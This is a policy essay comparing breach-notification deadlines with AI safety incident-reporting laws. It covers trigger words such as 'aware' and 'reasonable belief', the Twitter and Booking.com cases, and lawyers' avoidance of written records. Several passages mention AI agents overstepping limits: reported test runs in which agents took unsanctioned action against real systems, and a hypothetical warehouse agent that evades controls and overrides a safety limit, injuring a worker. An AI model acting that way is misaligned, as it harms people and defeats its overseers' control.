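# What data breach notification law teaches about deadlines for reporting AI safety incidents

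## Reporting deadlines in data breach law and in AI law

A data breach notification law requires an organisation that has lost control of personal data to notify the people whose data it held, a regulator, or both. California passed the first such law in 2002, every US state now has one, and since 2018 the European Union has given organisations 72 hours to report most breaches to a national regulator. Laws on advanced AI have begun to adopt similar requirements. Since January 2026, California has required the companies that train the largest AI models to report certain safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours from 1 January 2027, and the EU has its own reporting duties.

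Nearly all of these deadlines are knowledge-triggered, meaning they run from when the organisation learns of the event rather than when the event happens. Lawmakers had little choice, since nobody can report what they do not know. But this lets the organisation decide how hard to look and how to classify what it finds. More than twenty years of breach reporting show how organisations use that discretion. The AI laws are too new to have much of a record.

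### From the event to the regulator's desk

Every report follows the same sequence. An event occurs, and then a person or monitoring tool detects a sign of it. At some point the organisation knows enough for the reporting period to begin. EU rules call this "awareness", and US rules use terms such as "discovery", "determination" or "reasonable belief". The organisation then classifies the event by deciding whether it meets the legal definition of a reportable incident, including whether the harm or risk is above the reporting threshold. Finally, the organisation sends its report, and the regulator acts on it or just files it.

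Suppose an intruder copies a clinic's patient files on 1 March. A monitoring tool raises an alert on 20 March, but a technician sets it aside for later. On 2 April an analyst concludes from the logs that patient data left the network. The clinic's lawyers decide on 4 April that the breach is serious enough to report, and the regulator receives the report on 5 April, 35 days after the intrusion. If awareness began on 2 April, the clinic has met a 72-hour limit. If it began with the alert, the report is thirteen days late. In both cases, the limit does not cover the nineteen days between the intrusion and the alert.

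AI developers go through the same steps with less established tools. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes the usual detection setup, in which fast automated classifiers screen a model's inputs and outputs, slower ones re-examine whatever the first layer flags, and periodic log reviews look for failures that the real-time layer cannot detect. Automated monitoring still misses a lot. In one analysis of generative AI cloud services that the paper cites, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Developers also cannot see some signs of an incident because only a cloud provider or a company that has built a product on the model has access to them.

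### Breach law

In April 2002, intruders gained access to the payroll records of some 265,000 California state employees, who learned of it only weeks later. The delay led the legislature to pass a law, in force since 1 July 2003, requiring businesses and state agencies to notify any Californian whose unencrypted personal information an unauthorised person had acquired, or was reasonably believed to have acquired. The law set no deadline in days but required notice "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay".

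The law became famous in February 2005, when ChoicePoint, a data broker, told about 35,000 Californians that fraudsters posing as customers had obtained their records. Attorneys general in other states asked about their own residents, ChoicePoint wrote to more than 100,000 more people across the country, and other legislatures began passing laws modeled on California's. Alabama and South Dakota were the last states to pass one, in 2018. States were slow to set fixed deadlines. Florida set a 30-day limit in 2014, while California kept its open wording until a 2025 amendment set a 30-day limit from the start of 2026. California also added a requirement to notify state officials only in 2012, when it began requiring businesses that write to more than 500 Californians about a breach to send a sample of the letter to the state's attorney general.

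Congress never passed a general breach law, so federal rules developed sector by sector. Hospitals and health insurers have 60 days from discovering a breach to tell patients. If the breach affects 500 people or more, they must also tell the Department of Health and Human Services within that period; they report smaller breaches yearly. Since 2022, banks have had 36 hours to tell their federal supervisor after determining that a serious computer incident has occurred. Under a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule, listed companies have four business days to disclose a cyber incident in a public filing after deciding that it matters to investors. Since 2024, the Federal Trade Commission has required lenders and other financial firms outside banking to report breaches affecting 500 or more consumers within 30 days of discovery.

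The range of deadlines, from 36 hours to 60 days, makes more sense given who reads each notice. A bank supervisor may have to act the same day to keep trouble from spreading to other banks, while a patient mostly needs an accurate letter.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 33 requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, to notify the supervisory authority, the national data protection regulator, without undue delay and "where feasible, not later than 72 hours after having become ..." of the breach. A contractor that handles the data on the controller's behalf must tell the controller without undue delay but has no 72-hour limit.

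The article's 72-hour deadline is flexible. A controller need not report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, and it may report after 72 hours if it gives reasons for the delay. The report has to describe the breach, the approximate number of people and records involved, the likely consequences and the controller's response, but the controller may send this information in phases as it becomes available. This is an early form of staged reporting, in which a short first notice is followed by updates. Newer laws set out these stages in more detail.

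The last paragraph of Article 33 requires the controller to keep an internal register of all its breaches, including those it chose not to report, with the facts, effects and remedy for each. The supervisory authority can then check the controller's decisions about reporting. Without the register, an outsider could not tell whether the controller had a good reason not to report a breach or just found it convenient.

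In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring reports only for breaches likely to cause a high risk. Article 34 of the GDPR already uses that threshold for a separate duty to tell the people affected.

### Telling people and telling regulators

The two kinds of notice work differently, and the best-known study of breach laws concerns only one of them. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. Because US states adopted their laws at different times, the study could compare changes in states with and without a law, while controlling for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends. It found that adopting a law reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average.

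That is a modest effect, and the data are rough, since consumers often do not know how a thief got their details and many never complain. Still, the direction is plausible, because a person who receives a letter can freeze a credit file or watch a bank statement, and a company that wants to avoid sending the letter may spend more on security. Both mechanisms depend on notifying the affected person or on publicity. During the study period, the state laws mainly required letters to individuals, so the 6.1% figure is weak evidence of what a confidential report to a regulator achieves.

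The state AI laws use confidential reporting. Their reporting provisions do not require anyone to notify the people harmed by an incident, and California exempts the reports from its public records act. A report under these laws can therefore prevent harm only if an official acts on it or if the prospect of having to file it makes the developer more careful. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti did not test either effect.

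### The AI reporting duties

California's law, SB 53, was the template for the other two states' laws. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it. These incidents range from injuries following the theft of a model to some kinds of deception by the model itself. If the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must instead alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

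The form is short and covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally at the time. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but does not have to. This is weaker than the GDPR's rule on reporting in phases, which requires the missing facts to follow. California's reporting section also does not require a developer that reports late to explain the delay.

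According to IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, New York's governor approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment she signed in March 2026 brought the act into line with California's SB 53 but kept a shorter deadline. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces the wording, which gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred, or after learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it has. Reports go to an office in the Department of Financial Services, as KPMG notes in its comparison of the state laws. The department has applied a 72-hour deadline to cyber incidents at banks and insurers since 2017. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the act's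 effective date.

Illinois dropped New York's "determination" trigger for the reporting deadline and kept only reasonable belief. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the Senate's May version of the bill, requires the developer to report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours of learning enough to hold that belief. The Illinois Senate Democrats' announcement of the governor's signature gives the same deadlines and recipients. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits starting a year later.

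The EU's AI Act has one track for models and another for systems, the products that use them. On the model track, Article 55 covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a status the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers of these models must keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a consolidated text of the act's timetable, shows that the chapter containing Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

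Article 55 sets no deadline in days, but the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, does. The Code binds only developers that choose to sign it. A signatory must send a first report within two days if its model has contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The deadline is ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The Code sets out staged reporting more fully than any other instrument in the table below.

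On the system track, Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices, to report serious incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them, and sooner for the most serious. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of the AI Act in July 2026 but left Article 73 at the act's general date of application, 2 August 2026. It postponed the rules that define which systems count as high-risk to 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and 2 August 2028 for the other. Article 73 therefore formally applies, but in practice the duty starts only with those rules, because until then no provider legally falls into the category it covers.

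The same regulation changed who will receive some of these reports. When one company makes both the general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, the report will in most cases go to the AI Office instead of a national authority. Large AI developers will therefore usually report to the AI Office on both reporting tracks.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Trigger word | Deadline | Date of application |
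|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | "discovering" | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life or limb | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Office in the Department of Financial Services | "determination", or facts giving a "reasonable belief" | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | 1 January 2027 |
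| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Emergency management agency and attorney general | facts giving a "reasonable belief" | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | none | "without undue delay" | 2 August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories among those providers | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "become aware" of the model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days by severity | Voluntary; published July 2025 |
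| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authority; AI Office for most systems built on the provider's own model | "becomes aware" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026, but the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |

From January 2027, a developer covered by all three state laws will have 72 hours to report an incident to New York and Illinois, and 15 days to report it to California. Developers will probably plan for the 72-hour limit in all three states, much as companies with customers in many states learned to plan for the strictest breach law. The AI laws include a way to avoid duplicate reporting that state breach laws mostly lacked. California may designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to its own, and a developer can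 then satisfy the state by complying with the federal rule. Illinois has a similar clause, but the federal rule must also require independent audits.

None of the three states copied the GDPR's internal register. Their reporting sections do not require a developer to record events it judged to be below the threshold, so an official who later questions why a developer reported nothing will have no list to start from. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a comparison of SB 53 with the EU's AI Act by Gomez and colleagues (2026). The comparison found related gaps: no duty to report near misses, and no way to add up connected incidents that are each too small to report.

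### How AI incidents differ from breaches

European regulators receive about as many data breach notifications in a day as there are incidents recorded in a year in the AI Incident Database, a public collection. The law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* of January 2025 reports an average of 363 notifications a day over the preceding year. The database holds 362 incidents for all of 2025 and 233 for 2024, according to figures cited by Schwab and colleagues. The gap in reportable incidents is even wider, because the database accepts alleged harms and near misses involving any kind of AI system, and very few of its entries would come anywhere near the thresholds in the state laws.

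Regulators who receive hundreds of data breach reports a day learn what a normal report looks like and can notice when a whole industry stops reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services may wait a long time between AI incident reports, and a gap could mean either that nothing happened or that nobody reported it. The breach record is therefore a better guide to how organisations behave when a deadline depends on when they learn of an incident than to how many reports an AI regulator should expect.

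Data breaches are also familiar. The data and the methods of intrusion vary, but nearly always someone has seen, taken or lost information about people, and the organisation can usually work out whose. New kinds of AI incident, by contrast, are still appearing. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents that had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. A breach form would have no category for them. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute argues that regulation should begin with mandated transparency because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. That is a fair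 argument for requiring reports, but the same pace of change means that developers will often have to classify events that legislators did not foresee.

Breach laws also cover many more organizations than the AI rules do. They apply to hospitals, shops, schools and town councils, many of which will only ever file one report or none. The AI laws and the EU's model rules apply to a handful of companies. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in its guide to them. A regulator can get to know four or five companies well, and each can afford a team to meet a 72-hour limit. But having so few companies makes it harder to inform the public. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, in "anonymized and aggregated" form. If the year's total is one or two, and only a few companies could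 have been responsible, it is not obvious how the office can say anything useful without revealing which company it was.

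## When the clock starts

The clinic in the earlier example was either on time or thirteen days late, depending on which event counted as awareness. Regulators have had to settle that question for companies that had partial knowledge of a breach for days or weeks before they reported it.

### The legal tests

Article 33 of the GDPR does not define "aware". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, gives a working definition in its Guidelines 9/2022, using a test carried over from 2018. A controller is aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has occurred and has compromised personal data. The controller does not need proof or a count of the people affected.

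The guidelines also allow a controller that receives a tip or detects a possible intrusion to investigate briefly whether a breach happened. The Board does not regard the controller as aware during this investigation, but it has to begin as soon as possible and should usually end soon after the first alert. If the controller is slow and there turns out to have been a breach, the regulator may treat the delay as a failure to notify. Once the controller is aware, it has to assess the risk to people within the 72-hour deadline.

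Hospitals and health insurers in the US have less leeway over when the clock starts. The breach rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) counts its 60 days from "discovery", the first day the organisation knows of the breach or "by exercising reasonable diligence would have" known of it. Under the second part of that definition, known as constructive knowledge, a hospital that overlooks an obvious warning can be in the same legal position as one that read it. In its commentary on the rule, the Department of Health and Human Services says the period starts when the incident first becomes known, even if nobody can yet tell whether it legally counts as a breach, so the investigation uses up part of the 60 days.

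The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) starts its clock much later. A listed company has four business days to report a cyber incident after it determines that the incident is material, meaning roughly that a reasonable investor would consider it important. To stop companies from putting off that decision, the rule requires them to make it "without unreasonable delay after discovery of the incident". When the SEC adopted the rule, it gave examples of unreasonable delay, including deliberately deferring a board committee's meeting past the time it normally takes to convene. Unreasonable delay is much harder to check than the four-day deadline, because an official has to reconstruct what the company knew and how quickly it could have decided.

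The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, falls between these two. It gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a covered incident, starting when they "reasonably believe" it has occurred. In its proposed rule of April 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which will receive the reports, accepted that an operator may need some preliminary analysis before it can hold a reasonable belief. CISA expected technical specialists rather than executives to do this analysis, and expected it to take hours rather than days.

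CIRCIA's reporting duty is not yet in force. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, and that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. New York and Illinois also chose reasonable belief as a trigger, but there are no decided cases under CIRCIA to guide them.

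### Whose knowledge counts

An organisation learns of an incident through individual people, who may not tell each other. HIPAA treats the organisation as knowing about a breach once any member of its workforce or any agent knows, apart from the person who committed it. The clock therefore starts when a receptionist notices the breach, even if she tells nobody. The Federal Trade Commission's rule for lenders has a similar provision covering employees, officers and other agents.

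Under the SEC rule, the four days start when whoever has authority to judge materiality decides that an incident is material. That may be finance and legal executives or a committee of the board. What an engineer knows matters only because it starts the period in which the company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. Of the tests described here, this is the only one under which a company can properly let its most senior people determine when the clock starts.

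In the health sector, if a contractor is legally the hospital's agent, the hospital's clock starts when the contractor learns of the breach. If the contractor is independent, the clock starts when it tells the hospital. The European guidelines say that "in principle" a controller is aware once its processor, the contractor that handles data on its behalf, has informed it. In a case about Twitter, the Irish regulator had to decide how much room "in principle" leaves for exceptions.

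### Twitter: the message that arrived late

Twitter International Company, based in Dublin, was the controller of European users' data. Its American parent, Twitter Inc., processed the data for it. A bug in the Android app made a user's protected posts public if the user changed their email address. The bug dated from November 2014 and affected at least 88,726 people in Europe. The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry Concerning Twitter International Company (‘TIC’)* gives the dates of what followed:

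- **26 December 2018:** A security contractor working for Twitter Inc. receives a report of the bug through a programme that invites outsiders to submit them.
- **29 December:** The contractor sends its assessment to Twitter Inc.
- **2 January 2019:** After a weekend and New Year's Day, Twitter Inc.'s security team begins its review.
- **3 January:** Twitter Inc. assesses the bug as a potential personal data breach.
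- **4 January:** Staff open an incident ticket but fail to add the Dublin company's data protection officer, as their procedure required.
- **7 January:** The officer learns of the breach.
- **8 January:** The Dublin company notifies the regulator.

The company argued that it became aware on 7 January and reported a day later, within the 72-hour limit. In its full decision, the Data Protection Commission (2020) held that the company ought to have been aware by 3 January. On that view, the report was due by 6 January and arrived two days late.

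The Commission reasoned that a controller can have "constructive awareness" of a breach through its processor. Ordinarily, the controller becomes aware when the processor tells it about the breach. But the controller must make sure there is an effective process for this, and it cannot excuse a late report by saying the process failed, even if it failed only once. Otherwise, a processor could keep the controller's clock from starting by staying silent.

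Twitter's best objection was that Article 33 starts the clock when the controller has "become aware" of a breach and doesn't mention when it should have. Other articles impose the duty to have sound procedures, and the Commission acknowledged that a detailed examination of Twitter's procedures was outside its inquiry. Twitter also pointed out that it had notified eight breaches in about a year and that only this one was late. HIPAA's rule explicitly includes constructive knowledge, whereas the Irish regulator had to infer that standard from the purpose of the GDPR. The inference is reasonable, since companies would otherwise benefit from poor internal communication, but a company that read only Article 33 could easily miss it.

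The choice of 3 January also limits the decision. The Commission dated awareness from that day, when Twitter Inc.'s legal team recognised a potential breach, rather than from 26 December, when the contractor received the report, or 29 December, when Twitter Inc. did. It did so even though it criticised the slow start over the holiday, noting that Twitter's service does not stop at weekends. The company also wrote in its notification form that Twitter had not appreciated the severity of the issue until 3 January.

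Establishing these dates took five rounds of submissions from Twitter during the inquiry, and the Data Protection Commission found that Twitter's records lacked the detail to show whether it had reported on time. This violated a separate GDPR duty to keep a register of breaches. None of the three state AI laws includes that duty.

### Booking.com: a suspicion from outside

In December 2018, callers posing as Booking.com staff persuaded employees at 40 hotels in the United Arab Emirates to hand over their login details, which the callers used to read the reservations of more than 4,000 guests. On 9 January 2019, one hotel told Booking.com that a stranger who knew a guest's reservation details had asked the guest for personal information. On 13 January, the hotel emailed again about a second guest. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Booking.com Fined EUR 475,000 for Failure to Timely Notify Dutch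 Supervisory Authority* (2021) notes that the second email's subject line included "fraud", "leaked guest information" and "urgent".

According to Park's *Case Study of the GDPR Violation by Booking.com B.V.*, Booking.com's security team did not get involved until 31 January. The team confirmed the breach on 4 February, and the company told the Dutch regulator on 7 February. The report was on time counting from confirmation, but the regulator counted from the second email and found it 22 days late.

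IAPP (2021) explains that the first emailed complaint alone did not necessarily amount to awareness, but that Booking.com should have recognized it had a problem when a second, similar complaint came from the same hotel. The regulator gave weight to the exact reservation details the fraudsters had used and to the hotel manager's suggestion that Booking.com's own system was the likely source.

According to Mayer Brown's *Booking.com fined by Dutch data protection authority* (2021), Booking.com replied that it could not have told the regulator anything useful without an internal investigation. The regulator answered that a company short of facts can file a first notice and add to it later. It also did not accept the failure of the usual channels as an excuse. The hotel had emailed an employee instead of using the partner portal, which would have alerted the security team, and the employee did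 not pass the email on promptly. Wilson Sonsini summarises the regulator's position as being that a company must investigate every potential signal of a breach, whatever reporting procedure the parties have agreed.

The Dutch regulator's decision on Booking.com looks stricter than one of the European Data Protection Board's own examples. In that example, a customer receives a fake email containing real account data, and the controller becomes aware of the breach only after a short investigation has found the intrusion. Booking.com had comparable evidence on 13 January, so it could have expected a few days to check. Its security team later needed only four days. At that pace, a check begun on 13 January would have ended on 17 January, making the report due on 20 January. The regulator allowed no time for checking. Its decision is consistent with the example if only a controller that actually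 starts checking gets that time, because Booking.com's security team waited eighteen days. The company did not appeal, so no court has examined the regulator's reasoning.

### The trigger words in the AI laws

California's SB 53 does not define its trigger, "discovering the critical safety incident". If a court followed the health department's reading of "discovery" in HIPAA, the period would start when the developer first knew of the event, even if it had not yet determined whether the event met the statutory definition. A developer could argue that it has not discovered a *critical safety incident* until it knows that the event meets that definition. The wording can support either reading. SB 53 also lacks HIPAA's "reasonable diligence" clause, so it is harder to argue that a developer discovered something it should have noticed but did not.

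The 24-hour duty to report imminent danger has its own trigger, so a developer could be several days into the 15-day period when new information about the danger starts the 24-hour period.

New York's RAISE Act is more precise. Its reasonable-belief trigger depends on the facts the developer has learned, even if nobody there has concluded that an incident occurred. CIRCIA's trigger is slightly different because it depends on what the operator itself reasonably believes. Under the RAISE Act, a developer that has the facts cannot gain time by postponing the meeting to discuss them. But the period does not start until someone at the company learns the facts, however careless the company has been.

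New York's alternative trigger, a "determination" that an incident has occurred, adds little if the clock starts on the earlier date, because a developer that has determined this must already have had grounds to believe it. The trigger could delay reports if a developer persuaded a court that it may choose the later date. That argument is unlikely to succeed, because it would make the reasonable-belief clause almost redundant. Illinois avoided the problem by leaving "determination" out.

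The reporting sections of these three laws do not specify whose knowledge starts the clock. American agency law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn about matters within their duties, so a safety engineer's knowledge would probably be enough. It is much less certain whether the knowledge of an outside tester or a cloud provider would count. The Irish reasoning about Twitter depends on a division of responsibility between controllers and processors, which the state laws do not make.

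The EU's AI Act sets two deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems. Under *Article 73* (2024), a provider must report "immediately" once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. In any case, it must report within 15 days after "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" (an organisation that uses the system) becomes aware of the incident. For the maker of a recruitment tool, the 15 days might therefore begin when an employer using the tool notices the problem. The article does not specify when the deployer's awareness is "applicable".

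The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, released for consultation in September 2025, reduces that risk without removing it. Under the draft, deployers should inform the provider within 24 hours of identifying a serious incident. A malfunction counts as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it, even when a person acted in between, as when a system misreads a scan and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis. But the draft repeats "becomes aware" without defining it, and it does not allow for a short investigation, as the data protection guidelines do.

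The European Commission expects a provider to send an initial report within the two-day limit for critical infrastructure, even if it cannot yet tell whether the disruption is irreversible. By the same logic, doubt about an incident's severity should not delay other reports, since Article 73 allows an incomplete first report when needed to meet the deadline.

The draft does not cover the reporting of incidents involving general-purpose models. For those, the Code of Practice starts its reporting periods when a signatory becomes aware of its model's *involvement* in an incident. A developer may read about an accident in the news weeks before it learns that its model was involved. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission considers continuous tracking essential because early signs are often scattered, and companies may have lost or overwritten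 them by the time they become aware of the incident. Tracking records would also help to show when a developer learned of its model's involvement.

### Alerts, complaints and researchers' emails

An automated alert by itself rarely settles whether the clock has started. If a monitor raises a thousand alerts a day and only one is real, a single unread alert is not enough for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Under the GDPR, the alert would normally start the short investigation. Under HIPAA, an organisation that left a credible alert unread could have constructive knowledge. The state AI laws do not specify whether a developer has "learned" what is in its logs.

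The problem becomes sharper when the monitor is a language model, because it can write a summary stating that an agent disabled a safeguard and harmed someone, with the relevant log entries attached. If an employee had written that summary, the company would clearly have the facts. HIPAA's attribution rule assumes a person, since it refers to workforce members and agents in the legal sense, and the AI laws' trigger clauses do not mention machine-generated findings. These texts therefore do not settle when a developer learns of what its monitor has found. A regulator could reasonably argue that the developer has learned whatever the monitor has reported to a queue that staff are supposed to read, while the developer could reply that it learns nothing until someone reads the queue.

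Whether a user's complaint starts the clock depends on how detailed it is. The European guidelines treat a controller as aware at once if an outsider shows it clear evidence that it has disclosed personal data. The Dutch Booking.com decision extends this to two detailed complaints that pointed to the same source. A user who writes only that a chatbot "did something dangerous" gives the developer a reason to ask questions, but probably not yet a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. Ten users who attach similar transcripts are more likely to give it that belief. The Booking.com decision suggests that a European regulator would count their messages even if they never got past a customer service inbox.

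An outside researcher's email may contain better evidence than either. Twitter's case began with such an email, and the Irish regulator still did not treat the company as aware of the breach on the day it arrived. But a researcher who sends a working demonstration and logs of actual harm has done much of the developer's investigation for it. It is harder to decide when the clock starts if the email demonstrates a weakness but doesn't show whether anyone has exploited it, because the developer then knows of a risk but not yet of an incident. California's SB 53 also requires the state to let members of the public report critical safety incidents, so the researcher can send the same evidence to the Office of Emergency Services. This complicates matters for a developer that hesitates, because the state would have its own dated copy.

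### One event under each rule

Suppose a logistics company uses an AI lab's agent to run a warehouse. The agent evades the lab's controls and overrides a safety limit, and a worker suffers a serious but not fatal injury. On day 0, a Monday, an engineer at the lab sees an anomaly in the agent's commands but does not follow it up. On day 3, the logistics company writes to the lab about the injury and attaches the warehouse's logs, and the lab opens an inquiry. On day 9, the lab confirms that the agent caused the injury. On day 14, the lab's lawyers classify the event as reportable.

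The table assumes that the danger has passed, that every rule is in force and that each one covers the lab and the event. Not all of the data breach and securities rules would actually apply to a warehouse injury, but the table includes them to show how their trigger words would work. The two right-hand columns give the earliest and latest due dates that a lawyer could plausibly defend.

| Rule and trigger | Time limit | Earliest due date | Latest due date |
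|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: "aware" | 72 hours | Day 6, counting from the warehouse's message | Day 12, counting from confirmation |
| HIPAA: "discovery" | 60 days | Day 60, counting from the anomaly | Day 63, counting from the message |
| SEC: determination of materiality | 4 business days | Day 18, counting from classification | Day 18, if the lab decided without unreasonable delay |
| CIRCIA: "reasonably believes" | 72 hours | Day 6 | Day 12 |
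| California SB 53: "discovering" | 15 days | Day 15, counting from the anomaly | Day 29, counting from classification |
| New York RAISE Act: determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours | Day 6 | Day 12, or day 17 if the developer may wait for a determination |
| Illinois SB 315: reasonable belief | 72 hours | Day 6 | Day 12 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73: causal link; "becomes aware" | "Immediately"; 15 days at most | Day 3, with an outer limit of day 15 if the warehouse knew on day 0 | Day 9, with an outer limit of day 24 |
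| EU Code of Practice: aware of the model's involvement | 15 days for serious injury | Day 18 | Day 24 |

Under a uniform 72-hour limit, the report would be due on day 3 if the clock started with the anomaly, day 6 if it started when the warehouse's message created a reasonable belief, day 12 if it started at confirmation, and day 17 if it started at classification. The choice of trigger can therefore move the due date by up to fourteen days, more than the twelve-day difference between California's 15-day limit and New York's 72-hour limit.

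A short deadline can therefore produce a later report than a long one. If California's 15-day limit ran from the anomaly, it would expire on day 15, two days before a 72-hour limit that ran from classification on day 14. The lab also controls how long classification takes. If its lawyers needed another two weeks, a deadline that ran from classification would move two weeks later, while deadlines that ran from facts the lab already had would not change.

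## Whether the deadline discourages looking for incidents

In the warehouse example, an engineer noticed the anomaly and a customer sent the lab its logs. Without them, hardly any of the deadlines in the table would have started running. A company that would rather not report can exploit this in three ways. It can avoid looking, by leaving a system unmonitored or ending an investigation early. It can look but write little down. Or it can keep its findings within a small group, away from the people whose knowledge counts in law.

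A company that does not look for incidents has nothing to report, unless the law treats it as knowing about them anyway. If it finds an incident but keeps no record, the reporting period has still started, but a regulator will struggle to prove when. Keeping a finding from senior staff helps only if the law counts just their knowledge, which the SEC's four-day rule comes close to doing. It does not help under HIPAA, because any employee's knowledge is enough to start the period.

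Companies also have their own reasons to look, since an intruder they don't notice can keep stealing data. A reporting deadline is unlikely to make a bank turn off its intrusion alarms. It is more likely to discourage checks that do little for the company and would probably lead to a report, such as searching old logs for an intrusion that has already stopped. Direct evidence on such checks is scarce, but there is better evidence on what companies write down once they suspect a breach.

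### Lawyers and the written record

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews from 2020 to 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with cyber incidents. American courts generally let each side in a lawsuit withhold communications made to obtain legal advice and documents prepared for the lawsuit. Companies therefore often put an outside lawyer in charge of a breach investigation, and the lawyer hires the technical experts.

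A case against Capital One made lawyers doubt that this protection would hold. After the bank lost the data of 100 million customers in 2019, its law firm had the forensic company Mandiant write a report on the breach. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it. The court reasoned that the bank would have needed much the same report for business purposes, and noted that the bank had shared it with technical and management staff.

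Many lawyers responded by avoiding written reports. None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged a written report, and about half routinely told investigators not to produce one. One lawyer said that about 75% of cases ended in a written report before the ruling, and that more than 75% now end without one. An investigator said fewer than 5% of cases had a formal report, because a report would have to "document all the screw ups". Lawyers were more willing to ask for a report when the client's security had been good, so worse security failures tend to be less well documented.

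Most of the lawyers also confined strategic discussions to a "control group" of the client's key decision-makers. Technical employees might join a call to supply a fact and then have to leave. Restricting discussions this way does little to delay a reporting deadline, because the people in the control group are the ones whose knowledge is most likely to count as the company's. But it leaves fewer people who can later tell a regulator what the company knew, and it keeps the findings from the engineers who have to fix the problem.

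Schwarcz and colleagues found much less evidence that companies avoid looking for security problems. Most interviewees thought the value of preventing an intrusion far outweighed the risk that a damaging security assessment would come out in court. Some lawyers toned down such assessments, and one lawyer had a particularly bad assessment left permanently in draft. After a breach, investigators were wary of suggesting tests beyond those the lawyers had ordered, partly because a few law firms controlled so much of their work. One lawyer spoke approvingly of investigators who "don't turn over every single rock".

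The researchers acknowledge that their interviews cannot establish how common these practices are. They did not interview companies' in-house lawyers. The motive was mainly fear of lawsuits, not of a reporting deadline. By the time a lawyer hires an investigator, the company already suspects a breach, and the reporting period may have started. The study is therefore good evidence that companies will record less when the record could hurt them, but weak evidence that a deadline makes them stop looking for breaches.

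A legal duty to keep records may be a partial remedy. One lawyer described having a separate report written when the GDPR or HIPAA required a client to document what it had found. Such a duty can produce a record even where lawyers would rather have none, but the state AI laws impose no such duty for incidents below the threshold.

Regulators can also ask questions, but whether they get answers depends on what they can threaten. One regulator in the study rarely obtained forensic reports and relied on calls with the company's lawyers and IT staff. A state insurance regulator could usually compel insurers to share information about their own breaches because it could threaten their licences. California's Office of Emergency Services doesn't license AI developers, so it can't make the same threat.

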